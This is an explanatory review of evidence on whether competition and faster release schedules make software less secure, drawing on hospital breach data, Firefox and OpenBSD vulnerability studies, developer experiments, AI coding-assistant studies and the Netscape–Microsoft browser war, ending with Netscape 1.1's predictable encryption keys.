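In *Competition and Cybercrime*, Marti (2024) tested the reasoning about shared targets on hospitals' patient-record software. An attacker who finds a way into one vendor's product can reuse it at every hospital that has the product, so the discovery is worth more when the vendor has more customers. This gives criminals a reason to concentrate on the market leader, as they did in Ukraine in 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread through a tax program that about 90% of firms used.

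Marti matched breaches reported to the US health department with data on the software used at about 4,200 hospitals. For each hospital, Marti calculated the share of other hospitals with the same records vendor that suffered a breach that year. When the share with a criminal breach rose by one percentage point, a hospital's risk of a criminal breach rose by 12.5%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 24%. For mistakes, such as lost papers or an email to the wrong address, the increase was 5.4%, but the true figure could easily be zero. Marti expected this difference because criminals can repeat an attack on a vendor's other customers, while a file misplaced at one hospital does not endanger the others. Hospitals in the same state or purchasing group showed no clear tendency to suffer criminal breaches together.

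The evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. The estimates for crimes and mistakes are well within each other's margins of error, so the data don't establish that they differ. A vendor with badly written software would also produce clusters of breaches among its customers, even if it were small and no criminal had targeted it. Marti tried to account for differences in vendor quality by using each vendor's market share to predict breaches among its customers. With this method, the estimate for crimes was no longer statistically significant, and another version implied that a one-point rise multiplied the risk of a cyber breach by more than 4,000. Marti calls such results unbelievable and attributes them to the small number of breaches.

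Marti's study also tests whether sharing a vendor is dangerous, a narrower question than whether market concentration is dangerous. It doesn't compare a period when one vendor dominated with a period when ten had equal shares. Splitting a market would give attackers smaller targets, but each vendor would have to pay for its own security work. Geer also became less certain, and by Marti's account he and two co-authors concluded in 2020 that concentration had ambiguous effects on threats, vulnerabilities and the damage from attacks.

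Gaynor and colleagues and Marti do not contradict each other, because competition among hospitals is separate from competition among their software suppliers. A city could have ten hospitals that compete for patients, all spend too little on security, and all buy the same records system. By the reasoning of both studies, that city would be in an especially bad position.

### Whether customers and investors punish insecure vendors

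Marti's data also show that some vendors face little pressure from customers over security. About 38% of hospitals changed their records vendor at some point, but those that had suffered a breach were no more likely to do so. They bought firewalls, encryption and similar tools instead. This fits Anderson's account of switching costs, since moving years of patient records to a new system is slow and expensive. When choosing a first system, hospitals tended to pick the market leader in their state, and Marti finds no sign that security drove the choice.

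Investors seem to react to reports of software vulnerabilities. Telang and Wattal, in *An empirical analysis of the impact of software vulnerability announcements on firm stock price* (2007), used an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. On average, a software vendor lost about 0.6% of its value when someone reported a vulnerability in its product, or $60 million for a company worth $10 billion. The fall was larger where competition was strong, presumably because customers there can switch vendors more easily.

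This is evidence against the strongest version of the lemons argument, in which a flaw costs its maker nothing. It also suggests that a flaw costs a firm more when it has rivals, which gives a firm in a competitive market an additional reason to test before release. That reason may not be strong enough, because a firm that could lose its whole market by delaying three months may accept a fall of 0.6%. The study measures what investors expected to happen to the company, not whether it released its next product later or with fewer flaws. It therefore tests an incentive that could weaken the second of the three links, but does not test any of the links directly.

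### Why the results differ

The word "competition" means something different in nearly every study.

| Study | More competition means | What went with it | Link tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Other vendors have the same flaw | Patches 52 days sooner from competition among similar products, 24 from the threat of early disclosure | Part of the third (patch time) |
| Jo | One more browser maker in the market | Patches about 5 days later | Part of the third (patch time) |
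| Gaynor and colleagues | Five equal local hospitals instead of four | More breaches | The third, but among users of software |
| Marti | Fewer hospitals depend on the same vendor | Fewer criminal breaches, if the clusters come from attackers reusing their methods | The third |
| Telang and Wattal | A more competitive software market | A larger fall in share price after a reported flaw | None directly |

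The sharpest disagreement is between the two studies of patch time. When several vendors have the same flaw, customers can compare how quickly each one fixes it, and the fastest sets a standard for the others. Browser users can rarely make this comparison. Firefox and Internet Explorer ran on different engines, so they seldom had the same flaw, and few users would know that Microsoft had taken 100 days to fix a problem that never existed in Firefox. An additional browser maker therefore adds less pressure than an additional vendor with the same flaw, but it still takes users away from the others.

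The source of revenue may matter too. Browsers were free throughout the period Jo studied, while the earlier data include many paid products. The two patch-time results are consistent with Jo's model of free browsers and de Cornière and Taylor's model of paid products. No study has compared free and paid software over the same years, so this remains a guess.

Part of the conflict may come from firm size. If seven equal firms become six and the survivors divide the lost firm's customers equally, each has about 17% more sales. In the workshop version of Arora and colleagues' paper, 10% more sales was associated with a patch 2.5 days sooner. At that rate, the added sales alone would speed up patches by about 4 days. Jo estimates that losing one competitor speeds them up by about 5 days. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the figures come from different products and decades. But when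 a rival leaves a market, the remaining firms both face less pressure and gain customers, and counting firms cannot separate the two effects. Jo's result could be entirely due to size, in which case browser makers patched faster despite weaker competition.

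## Comparisons of fast and slow releases

Some researchers have studied whether faster releases contain more vulnerabilities, regardless of whether competition sped them up. Their work bears on the second link of the claim.

### Firefox on two schedules

Before 2011, a new version of Firefox could spend a year in early testing and another year in beta. In June 2011 Mozilla switched to rapid release, with a new version every six weeks, to get features to users sooner. From January 2012 it also offered a slow version, the Extended Support Release, built from the same code. Mozilla supported each slow version for about a year and changed almost nothing in it except to fix serious vulnerabilities.

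*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) used the two schedules as a natural experiment. On average, each fast version added about 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, so roughly a tenth of the browser changed every 42 days. An update to the slow version added about 4,700 lines. There was good reason to expect the fast versions to be less secure, because the US Department of Homeland Security had judged six of the 14 principles of Agile development, the approach behind rapid release, to be bad for security and only two to be possibly good.

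If so much new code made Firefox less secure, Clark and colleagues expected three signs:

1. More vulnerabilities would affect each new release while it was current.
2. Most of them would be in the new code, so they would not affect earlier versions.
3. People would find and disclose vulnerabilities at a faster rate.

To look for these signs, they matched Mozilla's security advisories with the National Vulnerability Database and Mozilla's bug tracker. This gave them 617 bug reports from the first two years of rapid release. Counting bug reports avoids the problem of several flaws sharing one CVE.

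The first sign was slight, with 465 known vulnerabilities affecting the fast versions and 420 affecting the slow ones over the same months. By version 16, Mozilla had added about 1.9 million lines of code to the fast version that were not in the slow version of the time.

The second sign was absent. Of the 465 vulnerabilities, 420 also affected the slow version, so they were in older code that both versions shared. In an average fast version, 75% of the vulnerabilities dated from before the switch to fast releases, 22% came from earlier fast versions, and 3% were in code new to that version.

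The third sign, a rise in disclosures, did appear. The average went from 22 every six weeks before the switch to 30 after it, an increase of about 36%. The dates in the study's table put the increase closer to 50%, because several of the later periods were shorter than six weeks. But only 16% of the 617 flaws were in code written for the fast versions. The other 520 or so were in older code, and the monthly rate for these alone was higher than the rate for all disclosures before the switch. More searching for flaws probably caused most of the increase.

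Slow version 17 was a frozen copy of fast version 17, so it contained everything Mozilla had added since 2011. The comparison shows that users gained little by choosing the slow version, but it can't show how secure Firefox would have been if Mozilla had kept its old schedule.

The 97% of flaws in older code is also much less informative than it sounds, as a rough calculation shows. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated that a Firefox vulnerability stays in the code for 1,339 days on average. They found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the same pattern as in Rescorla's model. Searchers would then find only 1 − e^(−42/1339), or 3%, of a version's new flaws during its six weeks as the current version. Suppose that each version introduces the same number of flaws and that search effort is constant. Over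 the 16 versions in the study, the results should be:

| Share of disclosed flaws | New code as flawed as before | New code twice as flawed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the current version's new code | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| In code from any fast version | 23% | 37% | 16% |

Even if rapid release had doubled the number of flaws in new code, about 95% of disclosures would still have been in older code. The second row is a better test, and it favours rapid release because 16% is below the figure calculated for code that got no worse. But the calculation assumes that people find flaws in new code as readily as in old code. If they take longer to find flaws in unfamiliar code, the 16% could be low for a reason unrelated to quality.

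### The honeymoon after a release

There is some evidence that they are slower. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and servers. It used vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and early 2008 for which someone had demonstrated a working attack.

Clark and colleagues found that in 431 of the 700 releases (62%), the wait from release to the first vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second. They called this a honeymoon. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Reports of ordinary bugs, by contrast, usually peak soon after a release, because users run into the obvious ones first. If vulnerabilities followed the same pattern, the first would appear quickly and the gaps would then grow.

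They attribute this to the time attackers need to learn new code. Once someone has found one flaw, the same tools and methods make the next one easier to find, and news of the flaw may lead other people to search for more. The honeymoon ratio supports this explanation, since it was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code as when it was in code from an earlier version.

The effect is smaller than it appears from the 62% figure, because if people found flaws at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases by chance. For releases from 2004, the share was 49%. Makers also tend to publish several fixes on the same day, which makes the gap between the first and second vulnerability very short regardless of what attackers have learned. About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the maker released the new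 version. When Clark and colleagues included these, the median ratio fell to 1.0, the value expected if there were no honeymoon.

It is also unclear whether the delay occurs because attackers need time to learn the code. In 77% of cases the first vulnerability affected earlier versions too, so attackers had already had time to study that code. A new release also has few users at first, which makes it a less attractive target.

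A larger objection is that a honeymoon measures how long flaws take to find, not how many exist. A release with 400 vulnerabilities and one with 20 could both have few reported flaws in their first few months. The honeymoon is therefore no evidence that fast releases contain fewer flaws, and it makes the low count in Firefox's new code harder to interpret.

Delay could still reduce harm, because a flaw hurts no one if the maker deletes the code around it before anyone finds it. This is the "moving target" argument from the Firefox study, and it would count against the third link of the claim even if the second held. But it requires flaws to disappear before attackers learn the code, and many in Firefox did not. Version 19 introduced 35 known vulnerabilities, and about 70% of them came to light only with version 21, twelve weeks later. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's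 Security Improve with Time?*, followed Firefox until 2020 and found that more than 91% of its vulnerabilities came to light several releases after the one that introduced them. These flaws remained while Mozilla replaced other parts of the browser, so an attacker who had studied the 2011 code could still use some of that knowledge in 2013.

The length of the honeymoon also depends on who is searching for flaws. All of this evidence comes from a period when it was mostly people who studied new code. In spring 2026, an AI search found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which suggests that the learning period may now be much shorter. Disclosure dates also don't show when an attacker found a flaw and kept it secret.

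### Does code get safer with age?

The Firefox study covers only two years. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied a longer period, seven and a half years, to find out whether software improves with age, like wine, or spoils, like milk. They traced 140 vulnerabilities through 15 versions of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. For each flaw, they examined the old source code by hand to find the version that introduced it.

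Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied, from May 1998. At least 61% of the lines in the final version also dated from then, so the old code's share of the vulnerabilities was about the same as its share of the lines.

OpenBSD's 1998 code got safer, but slowly. Half of its known vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to find. Searchers reported 58 in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second, and a statistical model estimated that about a third of the code's vulnerabilities were still unfound at the end. Rescorla's data mostly showed no clear decline, but they were less reliable about when each flaw entered the code. Neither study could measure search effort, so some of the decline in OpenBSD could be because people searched old code less.

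Ozment and Schechter also tested whether versions with more new code had more new vulnerabilities. The correlation was positive (0.53) but not statistically significant, and with only eight versions, the test could easily have missed a real relationship. Their data allow a better comparison, of the vulnerabilities per million lines of code reported within four years of release. The 1998 version had 5.8, and the code added in the next seven versions had a combined 6.2. The new code was therefore about as flawed as the old code had been, though individual versions varied from 0 to 21. The highest figure was for version 2.4, which added encryption software that people probably searched more closely for vulnerabilities.

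Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, for a total of 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from Firefox between 2011 and 2020. In both products, the number of known vulnerabilities per line fell from release to release. Part of that fall occurred only because people have had less time to find flaws in recent releases. The density in newly added code fluctuated without a clear trend, even though people have also had less time to find flaws in recent code. Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. Both programs improved because people kept removing old flaws.

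Shi and colleagues also found that Firefox had almost ten times the vulnerability density of OpenBSD. OpenBSD gets a new version only every six months, but other differences could also explain the gap. Firefox has far more users and far more people looking for flaws, it pays bounties for those flaws, and it has to run code from any website its user visits. Shi and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the earlier Firefox study, which compared versions of Firefox with each other.

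### Why Google found the opposite

Google's engineers reached an apparently opposite conclusion about where the flaws are. Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) examined memory errors, which are mistakes in handling computer memory that attackers can often exploit. It reported that about half of these errors in the Android phone system were less than a year old. A later post, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said, "The problem is overwhelmingly with new code".

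Google (2024) stated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. These figures come from an exponential decay formula, not from a count of vulnerabilities. With an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, vulnerabilities become e^(5/2.5) = 7.4 times rarer in five years, and with Alexopoulos and colleagues' average of 4.1 years, they become 3.4 times rarer.

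Android's later history is stronger evidence. From about 2019, its developers wrote more and more new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and their number fell too. If the old code had contained a large, lasting stock of such errors, they should have kept turning up at nearly the old rate.

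Most of the conflict between Google's argument and the Firefox and OpenBSD studies disappears once total vulnerabilities are distinguished from vulnerabilities per line. Suppose a program has 9 million old lines with 10 vulnerabilities per million, and 1 million new lines with 40 per million. The old code has 90 vulnerabilities and the new code has 40, so most are in old code, as in Firefox and OpenBSD. But a new line is four times as likely to contain one, as Google's argument requires.

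"New" also means different things. In the main Firefox result it means less than six weeks old, and in Google's it means less than a year. The average lifetimes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who analysed vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, imply very different answers for the two periods:

| | Average lifetime | Found within 6 weeks | Within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
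| Chromium (the basis of Chrome) | 758 days | 5% | 38% | 91% |
| Firefox | 1,339 days | 3% | 24% | 74% |
| All 11 projects | 1,501 days | 3% | 22% | 70% |

Android's rate is higher than any of these, with half the flaws found within a year. Even at that rate, people would find only about 8% of them in the first six weeks.

The OpenBSD data also fit this pattern. Each batch of code starts with a similar density of flaws, which then falls as people find and fix them. This would explain how both OpenBSD and Firefox could improve while their developers kept introducing flaws at about the same rate.

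Old code may seem safe only because nobody looks at it. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that people search old code very differently from even older code, but they have no measure of search effort. AI has found 15- and 20-year-old flaws in Firefox, so some flaws survive that long. Given the average lifetime of a Firefox flaw, a little under 2% should last 15 years, so a few such discoveries are not surprising. A large number would mean that the lifetime estimates are too short, because they include only flaws that people have found.

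If new code has a fairly constant number of flaws per line, a product race could make software less secure even if programmers are as careful as before. A firm that adds twice as many features to keep up with a rival may add twice as much code, and with it twice as many vulnerabilities. Researchers who compare only flaws per line would miss this effect.

### A short cycle is different from a rushed release

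Mozilla published a version every six weeks, but each one took 18 weeks to build and test, with six weeks each for development, stabilization and beta testing. Mozilla therefore always had three future versions in progress. Code still got much less testing than under the old schedule, when alpha and beta could take two years. The study is therefore some evidence that a large cut in testing time need not be disastrous, but it isn't evidence about a maker that skips testing to meet a date.

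A short cycle may even reduce the temptation to rush. If a feature needs two more weeks of testing on release day, a maker with yearly releases must either ship it without that testing or hold it back for a year, which could be expensive if a rival already has it. With six-week releases, the delay is only six weeks. In Anderson's terms, the shorter delay puts less of the market at risk, so more firms would find waiting worthwhile. None of these studies tested whether developers behaved this way.

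Counts of published vulnerabilities also leave out much of what testing achieves. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that many bugs found by automated testing never get a CVE, sometimes because developers fix them before the next release. For a similar reason, danakj (2024) suggested repeating the analysis with all of Chrome's security bugs in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a Chromium mailing list thread about the paper. A software maker that tests well could have the same number of published vulnerabilities as one that writes clean code, and a rival that copied only the release schedule might do much worse than either.

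There is less evidence on rushed work itself. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a large study of how security flaws enter code, found that developers with a high workload made most of the changes that contributed to these flaws. This could be because they were overworked, or because busy developers make most changes of every kind and would contribute most of the flaws even if their changes were no riskier than anyone else's.

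On Android, faster work has coincided with fewer flaws. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compared changes written in Rust, a memory-safe language, with changes of similar size in C++. The Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and among medium and large changes, developers had to withdraw them about a quarter as often. Google also estimated that Rust code had about 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line, though the estimate rests on a single flaw, which the team caught before release. Developers may have chosen Rust for easier tasks, which would exaggerate the difference in speed. But the Rust changes took less time because they had fewer mistakes to correct, unlike a rushed release, which saves time by leaving mistakes in the product.

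## Timed experiments and interviews with developers

A list of published vulnerabilities rarely shows why a programmer wrote the flawed code. Contests and experiments reveal more about the reasons, because researchers can give many people the same task and read everything they wrote. The results are relevant to the second link of the claim, that releasing a product earlier leaves more flaws in it.

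A clean test of whether shorter deadlines add security flaws would give half the teams two weeks and the other half four. The studies below set one time limit for everyone, or none at all. They can therefore show which flaws people leave when they work to a limit, and how instructions change the result, but not how many flaws a shorter deadline adds. *Studying Secure Coding in the Laboratory* (Ryan, Stol and Roedig, 2023) lists the research goals of 16 laboratory studies, and none concerns time pressure. No participant in the experiments stood to lose customers to a competitor, so they also cannot show how a firm behaves when it has rivals.

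### Nine teams with 30 hours each

In 2007 the Plat_Forms contest gave nine teams of three professional programmers 30 hours to build the same website, a community portal where members take a personality test and look for people they might like. Three teams chose to work in Java, three in PHP and three in Perl. The organisers did not mention security.

For *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner later searched the nine programs for vulnerabilities. Finifter read the source code, taking between 99 and 256 minutes per program, and confirmed every suspected flaw by building an attack. They also ran Burp Suite, a tool that attacks a running website without seeing its code. The two methods found 91 vulnerabilities: 52 by reading alone, 20 by the tool alone and 19 by both. If the methods were independent, this overlap would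 imply a total of about 146 vulnerabilities (71 × 39 / 19). That estimate is probably too high, because each method was better at finding certain kinds of flaw.

| Language | Vulnerabilities in each team's program |
|---|---|
| Java | 4, 5, 8 |
| PHP | 10, 10, 12 |
| Perl | 4, 5, 33 |

Programming language did not explain the flaw totals. Java did better than PHP by a statistically significant margin, but one Perl team had 33 flaws while the other two matched the best Java teams. Three of Finifter and Wagner's 19 tests were significant, and they would expect about one by chance. They call even their strongest findings suggestive.

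The kind of protection a framework offered seemed to matter more. For 37 of the flaws, the team's framework included a routine that would have prevented the problem if the programmer had called it. The framework offered protection that worked across the whole program, without a separate call each time, for only two flaws. In 30 cases the team had used the right routine elsewhere in the same program, so it knew about the danger but failed to call the routine everywhere it was needed. Haste may have caused these omissions, but unhurried people make them too, and no team had 60 hours for comparison.

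### Contests that scored features and security

Build It, Break It, Fix It, a University of Maryland contest, scored teams partly on security. Teams had about two weeks to build a program to a specification, then about two weeks to attack the other teams' programs, whose source code they could read. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019), Parker, Hicks and colleagues analysed three contests from 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams. Most participants came from an online security course and had about ten years of programming experience.

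The contest gave points for how fast a program ran but none for finishing early. A required feature that worked earned M points, an optional one earned M/2, and the fastest program gained up to M on each performance test. Builders lost 2M for each security flaw that another team proved. With M = 50, an optional feature earned 25 points and a flaw lost 100, so a team that cared only about points should have added the feature whenever the chance of it creating a flaw that someone would find was below 25%. A firm makes a similar calculation, but its users bear much of the harm from a flaw, so it can accept a higher risk.

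The choice of programming language involved a trade between performance and security. Programs in C or C++ ran fastest and scored higher at first, but they were 11 times as likely to have a reported security bug as programs in memory-safe languages that check types before the program runs. The teams picked their own languages, so some of the gap could come from differences between the teams rather than the languages.

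To find out why teams left flaws in their code, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues spent six months reading 94 projects from four of the contests. They identified 182 vulnerabilities and sorted them by cause (*Understanding security mistakes developers make*, 2020).

| Cause | Example | Projects affected | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team never attempted a necessary defence | Encrypting a log without any check that would reveal tampering | 50% | 72 |
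| The team attempted the defence but misunderstood it | Using a fixed value where encryption needs a random one | 56% | 71 |
| The team understood the defence but slipped | Checking whether a message number had appeared before, without ever saving the numbers | 21% | 39 |

In 78% of projects, programmers either left out a defence or misunderstood it. If haste mainly caused careless mistakes, this finding would count against the second link, because extra time does little to help a programmer who doesn't know that a defence is needed.

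However, the code alone doesn't show whether a team didn't know about a defence or ran out of time to add it. Votipka and colleagues presume ignorance, and for the less obvious defences they may be right. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for the database task, where 10 of the 15 teams left out some of the access checks that the task called for. The online course had also covered every defence the tasks required, yet 55% of its teams omitted at least one of the less obvious ones. One team switched off its database's tamper check and noted that this was to improve performance, though it may have misunderstood what it was disabling.

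Slips also became more common as the tasks became more complex, although the time allowed stayed about the same. The 52 projects for the simplest task contained one slip, the 27 for a task of medium complexity contained 16, and the 15 for the most complex task, a database, contained 22. The database projects had 2.5 times as many slips per project as the medium-complexity ones, or 6.7 times as many in a statistical model that adjusts for other features of the projects. A complex program offers more opportunities for slips however much time programmers have, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of time pressure. But a firm that adds features to match a rival without moving its release date similarly gives its programmers more complex work without more time.

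The 2014 contest almost became an unplanned test of a shorter deadline. The organisers first gave its 12 teams three days to build their programs, but then gave them about as much time as teams had in later contests.

### Developers whom nobody asked for security

A website should store passwords as hashes, the output of a one-way calculation, so that a thief who copies the database cannot read them directly. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) gave 40 computer science students up to eight hours to build the registration page of a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely. The other half believed the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use.

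Of the 20 students who received the instruction, 12 stored passwords securely. None of the other 20 did, and only two tried. Lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason, because students spent an average of 5.1 of their eight hours on the task. Eight of the 20 didn't know that hashing mattered. Three said they cared more about making the page work, and two said security was not part of the task. Many students said they would have done better for a real employer.

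Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested that excuse in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). Posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer, they hired 43 freelancers for €100 or €200 each, and later excluded one who suspected a study. Of the 21 told to store passwords securely, 13 did so in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not told. These figures are generous because the researchers counted any hash as secure. Six of the 17 programs they rated secure used MD5, an outdated method.

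The researchers then asked 18 freelancers with insecure submissions to add security. The median reply took 3.2 hours, compared with about three days for the original job, and 12 of the 18 now used a hash. One called the request "a piece of cake" and added MD5 in ten minutes. Another wanted €20 more. The offers also suggest that freelancers expect more money for secure work. At €100, 12 of 18 accepted the job when the description left security out, but only 11 of 31 did when it asked for secure storage.

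Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, reports that 36 company developers with permanent jobs wrote significantly more secure programs than the students. Like the students, they did better when someone asked for security.

These results suggest an explanation for insecure software other than competition. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) observe in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* that employers and clients without a technical background ask for software that works but rarely ask for security. If so, a firm with no rivals and plenty of time could still store passwords in plain text, much as Anderson's lemons argument predicts. A race could make this worse if managers in a hurry ask for security even less often, but the experiments didn't involve managers.

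### What internet companies told interviewers

Interviews can cover why a firm was in a hurry, which experiments leave out. Baskerville, Levine and colleagues (2001), in *How Internet software companies negotiate quality*, concluded that innovation and the push to market worked against software quality at internet companies. Baskerville and Pries-Heje, in *Racing the E-Bomb*, studied three Danish companies and found that they made little use of formal methods when building software, and that time pressure and unclear requirements shaped the work instead.

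The same group of researchers studied the subject repeatedly, which makes their evidence more useful than a single round of interviews. *From Exotic to Mainstream*, by Baskerville, Pries-Heje and Madsen, draws on four studies between 1999 and 2008. In 1999 the researchers saw companies desperately rushing to be first to market. By 2001 fast development had become routine, and by 2003 changes in the market meant companies needed to balance speed with quality. *How Software Companies Cope with Internet Speed*, by Pries-Heje, Baskerville and colleagues (2004), compares practices in 2000 and 2002 using data from ten companies, and identifies the market environment as a major factor in the changed attitude to quality.

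This is some of the best evidence so far for the first link, that rivalry brings release dates forward. Companies hurried while they believed that being first would win the market, and became more careful after the market changed. But the dot-com crash came in the middle of this period and also changed other things, such as how easily a start-up could raise money. Pries-Heje and colleagues also name lack of experience as a factor, so some companies may have become more careful because they gained experience. And "quality" covers crashes, missing features and slow pages as well as security, so a company could become more careful about the first three and still store passwords in plain text.

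Developers' own accounts of security under deadlines need similar caution. Some freelancers in the 2019 password study said they put function first because they lacked time, although Naiakshina and colleagues had set no deadline. They may have meant that other jobs were waiting, or that the fee did not cover the extra hours. Many also said that the client should have put security in the task description, including some whose description had mentioned it.

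### AI coding tools

AI tools can shorten development without a change in deadline, so they offer another way to test whether faster work means more flaws. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises three early experiments that compared people with and without an assistant, with mixed results. In one, among 47 students and professionals, those with AI wrote less secure code. In another, among 58 students, those with AI produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. In the third, among 25 participants, those with the assistant wrote safer code on the harder task, but the assistant made no difference on the easier one.

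Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 159 developers, who were assigned to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. All of them were asked to build a small web application and pay attention to security. Reviewers gave each program one point for each of five common kinds of flaw it avoided. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, but developers with more programming experience wrote safer code. With 53 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so it could easily have missed a small one.

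In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two hours for two Java tasks, setting up an encrypted connection and getting a user's permission to read a Gmail account. Each developer had GitHub Copilot for one task and no AI for the other. With Copilot, more of the programs worked, but the developers did not use the security functions significantly more safely. Only two of the 44 mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, although the researchers had told everyone that they would evaluate security. Many wrongly believed that their finished code was secure. When the researchers later gave Copilot specific security requests themselves, it avoided only some of the errors.

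Neither 2026 experiment found that AI made the code for a given task significantly less secure. But participants in both were told that security mattered, and the password experiments suggest that developers do much worse when nobody tells them this. The tools are also dated. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, and in both studies a person put the program together with an assistant's help, whereas by late 2026 AI agents could complete whole programming jobs.

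AI coding tools may also change how deadlines affect security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional software engineers, found that those who use AI do less of their thinking about security while writing code and more while reviewing it. A manager who cuts review to meet a deadline would then remove more of that thinking than if the team worked without AI.

Experiments with a fixed task also don't measure the effect of writing more code. If AI lets a team add features twice as fast, the product gains vulnerabilities twice as fast even when the code is no worse.

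## Company records and flaw reports from the browser wars

Netscape's managers could lose their company to a rival, and Microsoft's believed that Windows was at stake, which are risks that participants in experiments don't face. An antitrust trial later made many of Microsoft's internal emails public, and managers at both firms described their working methods to interviewers in 1997 and 1998. These records make the browser market a good place to study what a race changes inside a firm.

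Browser history falls into three periods. Netscape and Microsoft raced from 1995 until about 2001. Microsoft then had the market almost to itself with Internet Explorer 6. A second race began when Mozilla released Firefox in 2004, and it intensified when Google released Chrome in 2008. If rivalry alone made browsers less secure, they should have been most secure in the middle period.

### What the first race changed

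Microsoft released its first browser, Internet Explorer, in July 1995, and it was clearly worse than Netscape's Navigator. Five or six developers were working on it early that year, and more than a thousand by 1999. By then Microsoft was spending over $100 million a year on the browser, although it did not expect the browser to earn this back. In April 1996 Brad Chase, a vice president, called Internet Explorer "a no revenue product" but told the sales staff to worry about its market share anyway. Microsoft feared that developers would write programs for Navigator, which ran on many operating systems, and that customers would then need Windows less.

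The emails show that rivalry delayed a release, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. In January 1997 Microsoft decided to hold back Windows 98 until it could include Internet Explorer 4, although PC makers would miss the Christmas season. Paul Maritz, the senior executive who made the decision, wrote that the major reason was to combat Netscape.

Microsoft used the extra time to tie the browser more tightly to Windows. In 1996 it had begun putting browser code into the same files as operating-system code, so deleting those files would cripple the computer. Windows 98 had no way to uninstall the browser. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that Microsoft had combined the browser and Windows more than users' interests required, which made it easier for a virus that got in through Internet Explorer to infect the rest of the system. Windows 98 sometimes opened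 Internet Explorer even for people who had chosen Navigator, which exposed them to the flaws of both. Jackson based his findings about security on how the software worked, and had no count of infections. If he was right, rivalry made Windows less secure through a design choice rather than through rushed work.

Microsoft preferred to quote another of his findings, that Internet Explorer's rapid improvement gave Netscape an incentive to improve Navigator's quality. "Quality" covers speed and features as well as security, so the finding is weak evidence about how competition affected security.

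Netscape is closer to the usual picture of a rushed company. In mid-1998 its browser division had 110 engineers and 50 testers. It could not afford Microsoft's usual practice of pairing each developer with a tester, who tried new code before it went into the shared product. It had no fixed policy on how often developers should review each other's code, so some components got only a light check. Its engineers had to keep the browser working on about 20 operating system versions and had two or three weeks for final debugging.

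Netscape also kept adding features late in development. Three quarters of the way through work on Communicator 4.0, the successor to Navigator 3, it added Netcaster, which sent web content to users automatically. Microsoft was considering something similar, and Netscape wanted to release its version first. Netcaster never appeared in the product's written specification and performed poorly. Features added this late got much less testing than those built at the start.

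Yet Netscape aimed to release within a three-month window rather than on a fixed date, and it let its internal deadlines slip when a competitor did something new. The race seems to have reduced the time for testing mainly by adding work, and only partly by bringing release dates forward.

Some of the pressure also came from Netscape's smaller size. The early Internet Explorer teams were racing just as hard but had no budget limit, and they reviewed every code addition, which was more review than most Microsoft teams did. A rich company can pay for more checking even during a race. Managers at both firms said little about security in these interviews, though, so the interviews are evidence about how carefully the firms developed software in general.

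### Netscape's predictable keys

Flaws from the period are more direct evidence of what went wrong. The best known was in the encryption that Navigator used to protect credit-card numbers. Such encryption works only if an eavesdropper cannot guess its secret key.

In *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, Goldberg and Wagner explain how version 1.1 chose its keys. Netscape would not release the details, so the two Berkeley doctoral students had to take the finished program apart. On Unix computers, the browser calculated each key from the time of day, its own process number (which the operating system gives to every running program) and the process number of the program that had started it.

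An attacker with an account on the same computer could look up both process numbers and learn the time to within a second by recording the network traffic. The attacker then had to guess only the microseconds, which had a million possible values. For each value, the attacker could calculate the key and another number, which the browser sent unencrypted at the start of every connection. When the calculated number matched the intercepted one, the attacker had the right key. Trying all million values took about 25 seconds on a workstation of the time.

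An attacker without an account also had to guess the process numbers, which left at most 47 unknown bits, compared with the 128 that Netscape advertised for its US version. Searching 2^47 keys on the same workstation would have taken more than a century, but process numbers are easy to narrow down. For example, an email that bounced back from the target computer could reveal a recent one. If 20 plausible combinations remained, the search would take about eight minutes.

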